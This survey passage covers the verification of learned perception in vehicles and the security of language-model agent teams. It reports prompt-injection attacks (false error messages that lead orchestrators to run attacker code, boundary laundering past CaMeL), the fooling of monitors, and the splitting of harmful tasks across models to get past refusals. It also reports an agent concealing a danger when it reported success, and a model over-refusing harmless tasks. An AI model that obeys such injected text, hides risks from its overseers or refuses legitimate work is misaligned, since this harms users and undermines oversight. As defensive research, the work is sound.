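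Hedayatnia and colleagues reduced the mismatch by training the classifier on noise chosen to mislead it. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly with an R at least as large as the stated distance. These are results for ImageNet, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Method | Distance 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specially trained denoiser (2020) | 33% | 14% | – | – |
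| Existing diffusion model (2022) | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Classifier trained on misleading noise (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row comes from only 100 pictures and a different classifier, so its three-point lead over the 2022 result means little. With the same pictures and classifier, training on ordinary random noise gave 68% at a distance of 0.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also builds its classifiers with diffusion denoisers.

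Each figure uses the best of several noise levels, so no single system achieves a whole row. With σ at 0.25, Carlini and colleagues certified 71% at a distance of 0.5 but nothing at 1.0. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude only that p_a is above about 99.93% at the usual confidence level, which limits R to about 0.8. With σ at 1.0, some certificates reached a distance of 3.0, but the figure at 0.5 fell to 50%.

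A distance of 0.5 is also very small for an ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 pixel values. Spread evenly, it changes each value by about a third of a brightness step. Changing every value by eight steps, the limit in the DERAIL attacks on driving planners, gives a distance of about 12. The certificate also doesn't cover a visible patch or anything a later module does with the label.

Certificates also take time to compute. On the small images of CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues' system processed 825 noisy copies a second and needed 100,000 for each certificate, so certifying one image took about two minutes.

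### Matching a guarantee to an assumption

Smoothing suits a system that returns one label. For a vehicle, engineers need to know whether a whole sequence of actions is safe, and they can divide that proof between modules with assume-guarantee reasoning. Let P be the safety property and A an assumption about what one module receives from another. The basic rule is:

If M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ ensures A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

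In the mismatch example, M₁ is g, and A is the condition that the features move by no more than 0.08. The encoder ensures only a bound of 0.1, so the second premise is not established.

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, applied the rule to a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. The braking system's contract guarantees that the car stops in time if the camera network reports red, and engineers can check this with established tools. The network's contract would have to guarantee that it reports red whenever the light is red, but nobody can list every picture of a red light.

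They proposed proving the second contract piece by piece. A program groups nearby training examples that share a label and draws a region around each group, with centre c and radius r. A solver then tries to prove that

if the distance from x to c is less than r, the network gives x the same label as c.

The system's guarantee covers only the regions where this succeeds. For any other input, a runtime guard has to trigger a safe response.

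The traffic light was only an illustration, and the detailed results came from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones whose networks each have five inputs and 300 hidden units. In 125 of the 177 regions proved safe, the network never gives the wrong advice, while in the other 52 the proof rules out only particular wrong answers. Five inputs are far easier to cover than a camera picture, which may contain more than a million numbers. Regions around known pictures would probably cover so little of what a camera records that the guard would keep stopping the car.

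### What a taxiing plane needs from its camera

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) left the network out of their analysis and calculated what the rest of the system needed from it.

One example is an experimental system that steers a plane along a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera picture to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. To be safe, the plane must stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

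The researchers divided positions into three ranges and angles into three, which gives nine possible readings. Their program combined a model of the controller with a model of the plane's movement, and allowed the network to output any reading at any time. It then worked backwards from every unsafe state and removed the readings that could lead there. The remaining readings define the weakest assumption, which a perception module satisfies if and only if the system is safe with it.

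The assumption allows many mistakes. If the plane is to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine readings are safe, and all three make the controller turn left. One wrongly places the plane in the middle, and another wrongly has it pointing straight ahead. Developers can test a network against this assumption, which is easier to meet than perfect accuracy.

The program also worked with finer divisions. With 303 possible readings, the model of the controller and plane had 92,709 states, but a version of the assumption that uses only the readings had 301 and took 82 seconds to generate on a laptop.

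That establishes the first premise of the rule. The second premise is that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible to prove. They instead check the assumption at run time with a monitor that aborts if the readings leave the permitted sequences. The monitor uses only the network's readings because the system doesn't know the plane's true position. A model checker, a program that examines every possible behaviour of a model, confirmed that the modelled system with this monitor never breaks either safety rule.

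Under this guarantee, an attacker who controls every picture could force the system to abort but could not steer the modelled plane off the taxiway. In the published model, the plane's position follows exactly from its starting point and the commands it has received, so the monitor can in effect keep its own record of where the plane is. After one right turn from the centre line, the monitor accepts only readings that make the controller turn left. On a real taxiway, wind or a slippery surface would gradually make the record wrong, and the camera is needed to correct such errors.

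### Making a premise false

An attacker can make the system unsafe by making one of the assume-guarantee rule's premises false, even though the rule itself remains logically valid.

An attacker's obvious target is the premise about the learned module, which developers have to test if they can't prove it. The TaxiNet study also estimated how often its monitor would abort, using error rates from 11,108 ordinary pictures. When the plane was in the middle of the taxiway, the network placed it on the left in 0.2% of cases. If an attacker can alter the picture to produce that reading every time, the rate becomes 100%, and any probability calculated from the old rate is wrong. Even without an attack, the chance of an abort approached 100% as the journey grew longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

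Some systems try to detect when an assumption behind a safety proof has become false. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption currently holds. One assumption might be that the vehicle started in a certain area, and another that its sensor errors stay within a limit. If the proof needs both, the simplest method multiplies the two estimates, M₁ × M₂.

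They proved how far the product can overstate the truth. If the two monitors are wrong by at most e₁ and e₂, and the product is x, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least

(x − e₁) × (x − e₂),

provided x is larger than both errors. With errors of 0.05 and a product of 0.9, the proof guarantees only 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. It also requires the assumptions to be independent once the combined score is known.

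In simulations, the product predicted safety better than either monitor alone. For a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill, the product ranked a safe case above an unsafe one 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for the separate monitors. For an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, it did so 82% of the time, compared with 80% and 66%. But in the range of scores where the product was most overconfident, it overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points for both vehicles.

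Ruchkin and colleagues call the independence condition conservative unless the assumptions "share a cause of violations". An attack could be such a cause, but whether it makes the result too optimistic depends on how the proof combines the assumptions. Suppose two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together. If the proof requires both, assuming independence gives 81%, which is below the true 90%. If it requires at least one, as with a backup sensor, assuming independence gives 99%, which is too high.

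An attacker can do more damage by deceiving the monitors. Both calculate their scores from the same sensor data, so altering that data might raise both scores. If each monitor reports 95% when both assumptions are false, the product is about 90%, but the true probability that both hold is zero. The formula above is still correct, but e₁ and e₂ are now 0.95. Developers who estimated these errors from ordinary runs would not know that they had changed.

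### What engineers can verify now

Newer work gives more careful guarantees for learned perception, but on small systems. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) divide a vehicle's possible states into tiles and count how often the perception module makes each error in each tile. They use these counts to calculate a range for every error rate, and a model checker finds the lowest chance of success that those ranges allow. The method guarantees, with a certain confidence in the data, that the system succeeds with at least a certain probability.

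They tested this on a simulated agent moving towards a target and on the hill-climbing car, this time with a camera. The car's model had 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and took around five minutes to build. The method guaranteed a 99.9% chance of reaching the top from two starting points, but both were already near the top, with the car at or close to full speed. For the other agent, in one case it guaranteed only a 58% chance of success, although the agent succeeded in every simulated run, so this bound is correct but loose, like a product of Lipschitz constants.

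Peper and colleagues also check whether the guarantee still applies in a new environment by collecting data there and estimating the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. This probability was 65–78% in four unchanged environments and zero in all ten with large shifts in the sensor readings. The comparison left out smaller shifts, which the researchers couldn't clearly classify and which an attacker may well prefer.

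The single score for a system is the median over all tiles, because tiles with little data made the minimum unreliable. A system can have a good median and still perform badly in the worst half of the tiles, where an attacker would try to operate. The method also assumes that the data are independent samples from a fixed environment, but an attacker can behave normally during data collection and interfere later.

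*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes what can practically be verified in vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose models. Existing tools can prove properties of individual networks of the sizes used for control and some perception tasks, including networks that label every part of an image. Researchers have also used these tools to verify learned controllers together with a model of the vehicle, for example in an emergency-braking system. These proofs cover only specified sets of inputs, and realistic pipelines cannot yet be verified completely.

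Zheng and colleagues recommend verifying the contracts and interfaces around a large model rather than trying to prove the entire model correct. They also recommend checking that each data conversion preserves what the next module needs. A perception module should report units, uncertainty and the conditions under which its output is valid, and should be able to output "unknown". If a replacement module meets the same contracts as the original, developers may not have to verify the whole system again.

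The learned controller drives the vehicle only while a runtime monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. Otherwise, a simpler controller with proven safety properties takes over and might apply the brakes. This makes it possible to use the large model without trusting it completely.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is valid only if the data it receives represent the world correctly. The monitor therefore needs a data source that the attacker doesn't control, as does the geometric filter that Bouzidi and colleagues recommend for driving planners.

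## Prompt injection between agents and information-flow guarantees

In a team of language-model agents, an attacker can often influence every data source available to the agent in charge. That agent gets most of its information about events from the other agents' reports, which may repeat text that an attacker wrote.

Developers build such teams by giving each agent a few tools, such as a web browser, a file reader or a program that runs code. An orchestrator, usually also an agent, divides up the user's request and picks the next agent based on the replies so far. Those replies contain results, as well as status reports and error messages that help the orchestrator recover from failures.

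### Hijacking a team with a false error message

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that uses false error messages to take over teams of agents coordinated by an orchestrator. The user asks about a file or web page. The agent that opens it finds what looks like an error notice, saying that the contents can only be seen by running them as a program. The agent includes this notice in its report. To finish the user's task, the orchestrator then tells another agent to run the attacker's program. In most of the tests, that program would have given the attacker remote control of the computer.

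Security engineers call the agent that passes on the notice a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. The orchestrator would have less reason to trust the notice if it came directly from a stranger's web page.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks for building teams: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. They ran AutoGen with two kinds of orchestrator, Magentic-One and Selector, and also with a fixed speaking order. The models date from 2024. In the main test, a web page led the team to download the attacker's program and run it. The researchers used two wordings of the user's request and three styles of error message, with ten runs of each combination. The teams ran the program at these rates:

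| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

These are system-level success rates. The paper reports row averages of 45% to 64%, but the printed values in the AutoGen rows average 67% to 77%.

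Three older prompt injections, written for single agents, succeeded only 0% to 1% of the time against the same teams. When the user openly asked for the malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, and GPT-4o mini ran it only 6% of the time. The Gemini models never refused and ran it about 40% of the time, so their results are weaker evidence about teams in particular.

The older injections were a fairly weak comparison, because nobody had tuned them for these teams. The false error message is also a prompt injection in the broad sense, but it targets the decision about which agent acts next.

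Some agent teams ran harmful code even though one agent had objected. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning people not to run it, and a third agent ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger but didn't mention it when reporting success to the orchestrator.

Other forms of the attack succeeded less often. When the false error and the program were on the same page, AutoGen teams ran the program about 20% of the time. With GPT-4o and a malicious web page, a Crew AI team collected personal data and sent it to the attacker in 27% of runs. Triedman and colleagues left tests of defences to later work. Better safety training for each agent might lower all these rates, but guaranteeing that such attacks fail would require limiting what untrusted text can influence.

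### Noninterference

Computer scientists have studied such limits since the 1980s. One is noninterference, which Küchler and colleagues' checker can prove for users who share a batch. The same idea applies to any group of inputs that must have no effect on certain outputs. Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, explain the original version, by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, which covers systems whose inputs completely determine their outputs. Let i be a sequence of inputs, and let P(i) be the same sequence with all the secret inputs removed. The system is secure if, for every i,

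public outputs from i = public outputs from P(i).

Anyone who sees only the public outputs then learns nothing about the secret inputs.

The equation can also describe protection against prompt injection if P removes the untrusted inputs and the outputs are the actions to protect. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes these two uses of information-flow control. Confidentiality keeps sensitive data from reaching people who aren't authorized to see it, while integrity keeps untrusted data from influencing important actions. An agent that reads private email and browses the web needs both protections.

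Many systems make random choices or depend on timing, so the same inputs can lead to different outputs. For these systems, Brackin and colleagues describe a condition called deducibility security, which requires that nothing a public observer sees can rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

Daryl McCullough found that connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. He studied the problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). Brackin, McCullough and colleagues give a small example.

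System A can send secret messages at any time, and it counts the ones it has sent or received. At some point it publicly announces "stop", followed by "odd" or "even" depending on the count. An observer who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because one extra outgoing message would have changed the answer. System A is therefore secure by itself, and so is System B, which works the same way except that it receives "stop" instead of announcing it.

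Now connect them, so that each sends its secret messages to the other and A's "stop" goes to B. Every message between them adds one to both counts. If they exchange s messages, and a and b secret inputs reach them from outside, the counts are

s + a for A, and s + b for B.

With no secret inputs from outside, the two answers always match. If one system outputs "odd" and the other "even", a + b must be odd, so the observer knows that at least one secret input has arrived.

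The leak depends on messages flowing both ways. If B sent its secret messages somewhere else, it could change its own count without changing A's, so a mismatch would prove nothing.

McCullough proposed a stronger condition called restrictiveness, which requires that a secret input never change any part of the system's state that affects later public behaviour. B violates it because a secret message just before "stop" changes the count that determines its public answer. Brackin and colleagues prove that connecting two restrictive systems, even in both directions, produces another restrictive system. Their proof requires each system to accept any input at any time, since refusing an input could reveal something.

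### The trouble with feedback

McCullough's original example did not show which feature of the connection caused the failure. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, identified it by studying three arrangements separately. In a product, two systems run side by side without communicating. In a cascade, one system's output becomes the other's input, as in a pipeline. With feedback, the second system also sends output back to the first.

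McLean applied this to several properties, including generalized noninterference, which McCullough's example violates. Generalized noninterference requires that any public behaviour remain possible whatever the secret inputs are. Products and cascades of systems with this property also have it, but feedback can destroy it. The property relies on a system having enough alternative behaviours to keep the observer in doubt. In a feedback loop, each system's behaviour must fit the other's at every step, which eliminates many of those alternatives.

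McLean also calculated how much could leak. In a version of McCullough's example, two programs process secret messages until a public "cancel" command arrives. A program that has no message at that point prints "nothing to cancel" half the time. A fast enough program is always idle when the command arrives, so on its own it leaks nothing. But when the two programs form a loop, they pass any secret message back and forth, so one of them always has it. The chance that both print the notice is 25% if nobody has sent a secret message and zero if somebody has. A malicious program with access to secrets could use this difference to leak about a sixth of a bit each time.

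A property that McLean calls separability is preserved under all three arrangements, but it also forbids public events from affecting secret ones. A system that keeps a secret log of public activity therefore can't satisfy it.

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback, and found a way to preserve it with feedback. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld show in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each meet the security condition that several real tools enforce and still form an insecure system when they run in parallel.

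### How CaMeL protects a single agent

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) applies information-flow control to language-model agents. It follows Willison's earlier proposal to split an agent into two models, one that can use tools but never reads untrusted data and another that reads the data but has no tools.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the design, in which a planning model turns the user's request into a plan and a quarantined model handles the untrusted data. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan, records where every value came from and checks security policies before each tool call.

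Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise meeting notes and email the summary to Ana. The planning model writes a short program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them, and sends the result to Ana. If the notes contain an attacker's hidden instruction to delete the user's files, the quarantined model might write a misleading summary, but the program has no step that deletes anything.

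If the plan takes Ana's address from the notes, the attacker could substitute another address without changing the plan. But the interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, so a policy can stop the agent from sending private data to it.

Even without policies, CaMeL provides control-flow integrity. This means the user's request and other trusted information determine a plan containing every tool call the agent might make, and the agent can't depart from it.

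The protection makes agents somewhat less useful. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL's interpreter also runs plans written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as exceptions, which redirect a program when an error occurs, make strong information-flow guarantees difficult. It recommends a simpler language designed for security.

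### Untrusted data that becomes an instruction

CaMeL treats whatever the user writes as trusted, but in a team, an agent's "user" may be another agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a team is secure when CaMeL protects every agent in it.

Their example has three agents, all using GPT-5.2. A database agent can query a database of job applicants, a notification agent can send emails and Slack messages, and an orchestrator instructs both. The user asks the orchestrator to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

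The database agent's planning model writes a query without seeing the result. The interpreter runs the query and returns the records, including the planted instruction, to the orchestrator. The orchestrator's planning model doesn't see the records either. It has already written a plan to request them, have the quarantined model summarise them, and tell the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. Up to this point, CaMeL works as intended, and both plans are the same as they would be without the attack.

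The orchestrator's program then pastes the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the planted instruction and adds a step that emails the applicants' data to the attacker.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because one agent trusts data that the previous agent treated as untrusted. In contract terms, the notification agent's guarantee assumes that the message is trustworthy, but nothing requires the orchestrator to ensure this.

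The agents had no security policies in this test. A policy for the notification agent alone might not have helped, since it would have treated the attacker's address as part of the user's request. A policy that kept untrusted text out of the orchestrator's messages would have worked, but it would amount to the repair the researchers propose.

Protecting each agent stops some attacks on teams. In one known attack, text in a public database makes the database agent look up private records. The attack has to change that agent's own plan, and it failed in all five trials with CaMeL.

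### Why the guarantee fails for almost any team

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that the problem extends beyond their example to teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent except the top one takes instructions from a single parent and uses its own sub-agents as tools. Any such team with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property.

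The proof relies on an expressivity assumption, meaning that the agents are flexible enough to carry out certain simple requests. It has two parts:

- For any agent and any of its tools, some request makes the agent use the tool and return the result.
- For any agent, any two of its tools and any input to one of them, some request makes the agent use that tool and then call the other with an input that depends on the result. The two tools may be the same, and sub-agents count as tools.

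Let X be an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data. The team has at least two agents, so X has a sub-agent or a parent.

If X has a sub-agent, some request makes X use the tool and then give the sub-agent an instruction that depends on the result, so the sub-agent's plan depends on untrusted data.

If X has a parent, some instruction makes X use the tool and return the result to the parent. Some request makes the parent give X this instruction, followed by a second one that depends on X's answer. X's second plan therefore depends on untrusted data that X fetched.

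The theorem depends mainly on the assumption, which seems reasonable for general-purpose agents, since "look this up and ask a colleague to deal with it" is a common request. But the theorem shows only that at least one request exposes the team, not that most requests do or that an attacker will succeed when one does.

The second case resembles the feedback in McLean's theory, because data travels from X to its parent and back. The parallel is limited, because the first case needs no return path. In the applicant example, the harmful text travels one way, from the database agent through the orchestrator to the notification agent. This is a cascade, which normally preserves generalized noninterference.

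McLean's result doesn't apply to the agent team because it assumes that every output goes to an input with the same label, secret or public, whereas the team sends an untrusted output to a trusted input. McCullough's systems leak even though every connection is correctly labelled. Boundary laundering is a labelling mistake, so engineers can correct it without removing feedback.

### A separate channel for data

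The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values, such as "recipient" and "content". The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction and can use the values in its program without seeing what they contain. For example, the orchestrator would tell the notification agent to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, and pass the summary separately.

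The interpreter enforces two rules, because telling agents to use the two channels correctly wouldn't guarantee that they do. First, an instruction to another agent must not depend on the output of any tool, which provides control-flow integrity. Second, every value keeps the record of its origin when it moves between agents, which lets developers apply security policies across the whole team of agents.

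The first rule is enough because the top agent's plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, and each instruction in it to a sub-agent must also come from trusted information. The sub-agent's plan therefore depends only on trusted information too. Replacing every call to a sub-agent with that sub-agent's plan, level by level, gives one plan for the whole team that untrusted data has not influenced.

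A planning model that can't see the data may do a task badly. In one test, a user wanted to send feedback to two people about their websites. When CaMeL protected each agent separately, the orchestrator pasted the text of a website into an instruction, and the agents sent a malicious link to another user. With multi-CaMeL, the attack failed, but the planning model wrote the feedback before any agent had opened the websites. Peters-Gill and colleagues counted the task as completed, although the feedback praised the "clean design" of a page that contained little more than an email address and the planted instruction.

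### Attack rates and lost usefulness

To measure security, the researchers turned AgentDojo into a benchmark for teams, MultiAgentDojo, by dividing its tools among two to four sub-agents and adding an orchestrator. It has 97 ordinary tasks. For each model and defence, they ran 949 cases with a planted attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded and how often the team completed its task when there was no attack:

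| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL in each agent | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
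| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 68% | 44% | 35% |

Protecting each agent separately removed nearly all the successful attacks. The remaining 0.2%, about nine cases across all five models, all involved boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped those too.

These attacks are a weak test because GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, yet Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. An attacker who knew that CaMeL protected each agent could write text designed to end up in another agent's instructions, and would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time. Flash-Lite's low attack rate may also reflect its limited ability, since it completed only 28% of ordinary tasks. The argument about multi-CaMeL's plans is therefore better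 evidence for it than the zeros in the table.

The loss of usefulness is large for most of the models. Multi-CaMeL lowered usefulness by about 21 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and about 50 each for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Fable 5 refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark's setting resembled an attack. It completed 91% of the remaining tasks without CaMeL and 84% with either version of CaMeL.

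On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for managing industrial equipment, the average score fell from 79% without CaMeL to 58% with CaMeL in each agent and 55% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the drop therefore comes from CaMeL itself. Stronger models generally lost less, but not always. GPT-5.5 lost 8 points on this benchmark, and Claude Fable 5 lost about 20.

Many failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can read a reply and decide to search again, but a CaMeL agent can search again only if its plan already allows for it. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the parent's program continued without accounting for the change.

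### Choosing among planned steps

Control-flow integrity prevents an attacker from adding steps to a plan, but not from influencing which of the planned steps the team takes. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice immediately if an email describes it as urgent, and otherwise to hold it for review. Anyone who can write the email can trigger the payment. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation.

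Noninterference would forbid it, because the untrusted email changes what the team does. But a team that fully satisfied noninterference could never let an email affect a payment, which would rule out many useful tasks. Developers can reduce the risk with policies, such as requiring the user's approval for every payment, no matter which steps in the plan led to it.

The current software also mishandles some branches. Suppose a program sets an instruction to "archive the file" and changes it to "delete the file" only if a web page contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the interpreter skips the change and may continue to treat the instruction as trusted, even though the web page determined its content. CaMeL's interpreter misses some dependencies of this kind, and multi-CaMeL inherits the problem. The argument for multi-CaMeL assumes that the interpreter enforces its rules perfectly,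 so the published version doesn't fully provide the guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only teams of agents arranged as trees. Agents that share a memory, message one another freely or remember earlier conversations could pass untrusted text through other routes. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest applying the same principle to every route, so that information never becomes more trusted just by moving from one agent to another. The principle would also have to apply to hidden states passed between models.

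### Tracking data through a language model

If a model reads data from several sources, nobody can say for certain which of them influenced its answer. CaMeL avoids this problem by keeping untrusted data away from the planning model. According to *SPA*, the FIDES system merges the labels of everything its planning model has read into one and checks each tool call against it. This is cautious, but a single untrusted page can restrict everything the agent does afterwards.

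*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this gradual loss of freedom "label creep" and studies how it depends on the number of agents, their arrangement and the tools each one has. Dividing work among agents can help, because an agent that never reads the untrusted page stays free to act.

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent reads the untrusted data and returns a labeled answer. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, the sub-agent may use tools, but the system limits which ones after it has read something untrusted. The main agent can pass the answer on without reading it, but if it does read it, the same restrictions apply to the main agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much information from each source an answer contains. Estimates would permit more actions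 but provide weaker protection than a guarantee.

### Leaks that no single run reveals

Checking each action separately can miss a leak, even if every check is correct. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, give the example of an assistant that may tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where the user has an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 in a run where the same meeting is a confidential job interview, although the user is free at the same times in both. Either offer is acceptable by itself, but someone who knows the pattern can tell from the offer whether the user has an interview.

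Like noninterference, this rule is about pairs of runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of it. Every run is acceptable on its own, so any alarm about a single run would be false. They also examined the designs of six defences for agents, including CaMeL, and concluded that none compares runs, but they did not test the software.

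The researchers tested nine language models as monitors. When the models checked one action at a time, eight never blocked the leak in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked it three times. When the models saw both runs together, eight caught it every time, and the other, Llama 4 Maverick, caught it 17 times. The researchers wrote these leaks deliberately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't leak in any of 80 trials when they tested it as the scheduling assistant.

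Developers can look for such leaks by comparing runs, or they can block more actions and accept false alarms. They can also prevent the leaks by having a separate process write the reply from only the free and busy times. The reply then can't depend on the interview, but the extra step takes time, and the assistant can't use the private details even when they would help.

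## Safe parts that combine into an unsafe system

The scheduling assistant leaked its user's secret through two offers that were each acceptable on their own. Whole models can also cause harm together while each behaves as its developers intended. An attacker may only need to ask different models for different things and combine the results, without fooling any of the models, as a joint attack does, or hiding instructions in their data.

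### Splitting a task between two models

Developers usually test models for misuse one at a time. The most capable models refuse harmful requests, while weaker open models often comply but do the work badly, so both kinds can pass. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) shows how an attacker can still complete a harmful task by using the capable model for the hard but harmless parts and the weaker model for the easy but harmful ones.

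They tried four kinds of task. For the code and the images, the researchers chose the split themselves. For the hacking scripts and the tweets, the weaker model proposed related harmless tasks, the capable model solved them, and the weaker model used the solutions as examples. These are the system-level success rates:

| Task | Capable model alone | Weaker model alone | Weaker model doing every part | Both models |
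|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security flaw | 0% | 2% | 3% | 43% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic scenes | 0% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | 1.5% | 11% | 8.5% | 21.5% |
| Tweets to turn two users against a politician | 0% | 18% | 25% | 34% |

The capable model was DALL-E 3 for the images and Claude 3 Opus for everything else. The weaker models were Llama 2 70B for the code, Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the images, Mixtral for the scripts and Mistral 7B for the tweets.

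The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because an attacker can split a task without using a second model. In that comparison, the second model helped a great deal with the code but only modestly with the tweets. When the tweets targeted one user instead of two, the second model raised the success rate only from 68% to 72%. The results also depend on which models are paired. Mistral 7B wrote flawed code 24% of the time by itself and 50% of the time with Opus, so it was not very safe to begin with.

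GPT-4 judged everything except the images, which the researchers labelled without knowing how each one had been made. GPT-4 also played the Twitter users, so the tweet results are weak evidence about persuading real people. Jones and colleagues made only weak attempts to jailbreak the capable models, and a good jailbreak might have exceeded some of these success rates. But splitting a task doesn't require a jailbreak, so it could still work on a model that can't be jailbroken.

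### Harder tests and newer models

All of these models are now old. By 2025, open models could complete most existing misuse tests without help, which made those tests useless for measuring what a second model adds. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced 50 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity that weak models usually got wrong and well-guarded models refused.

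GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3% of the time when asked directly, and 19% of the time with the most effective of four jailbreaks. When a small open model split the questions into harmless ones for GPT-5 and combined the replies, 45% to 51% of the answers were correct. The small model would have got some right by guessing, but far fewer.

Splitting has less of an advantage over jailbreaking when jailbreaks work. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one jailbreak scored 67%, compared with 66% for splitting. Splitting lowered accuracy on questions that the strong model was willing to answer, so the gain on forbidden questions came from avoiding refusals, not from the extra computation.

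Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested agents on 253 harmful tasks, such as tampering with records. They gave all the pieces of a task to the same model and erased the conversation after each piece, so they tested splitting tasks rather than combining models. Six of the seven agents, including ones running on GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, these agents refused at least one piece in only 5.5% to 17% of tasks. The share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. A weak open model with its refusals removed attempted every whole task and completed none.

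Three safety filters each rated about 97% of the pieces harmless. A typical task had six pieces, so if each filter's decisions were independent, it would flag at least one piece in about 17% of tasks (1 − 0.97⁶). Whether that helps a provider depends on how often the filter flags ordinary users.

An attacker can also combine models during training. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on a guarded model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured how much of the gap between the two models this closed:

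(score after training − score before) / (guarded model's score without safeguards − score before).

For Llama 3.3 70B, the result was 39% with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 71% with answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, both measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. Training on textbooks or on the open model's own answers helped little or not at all.

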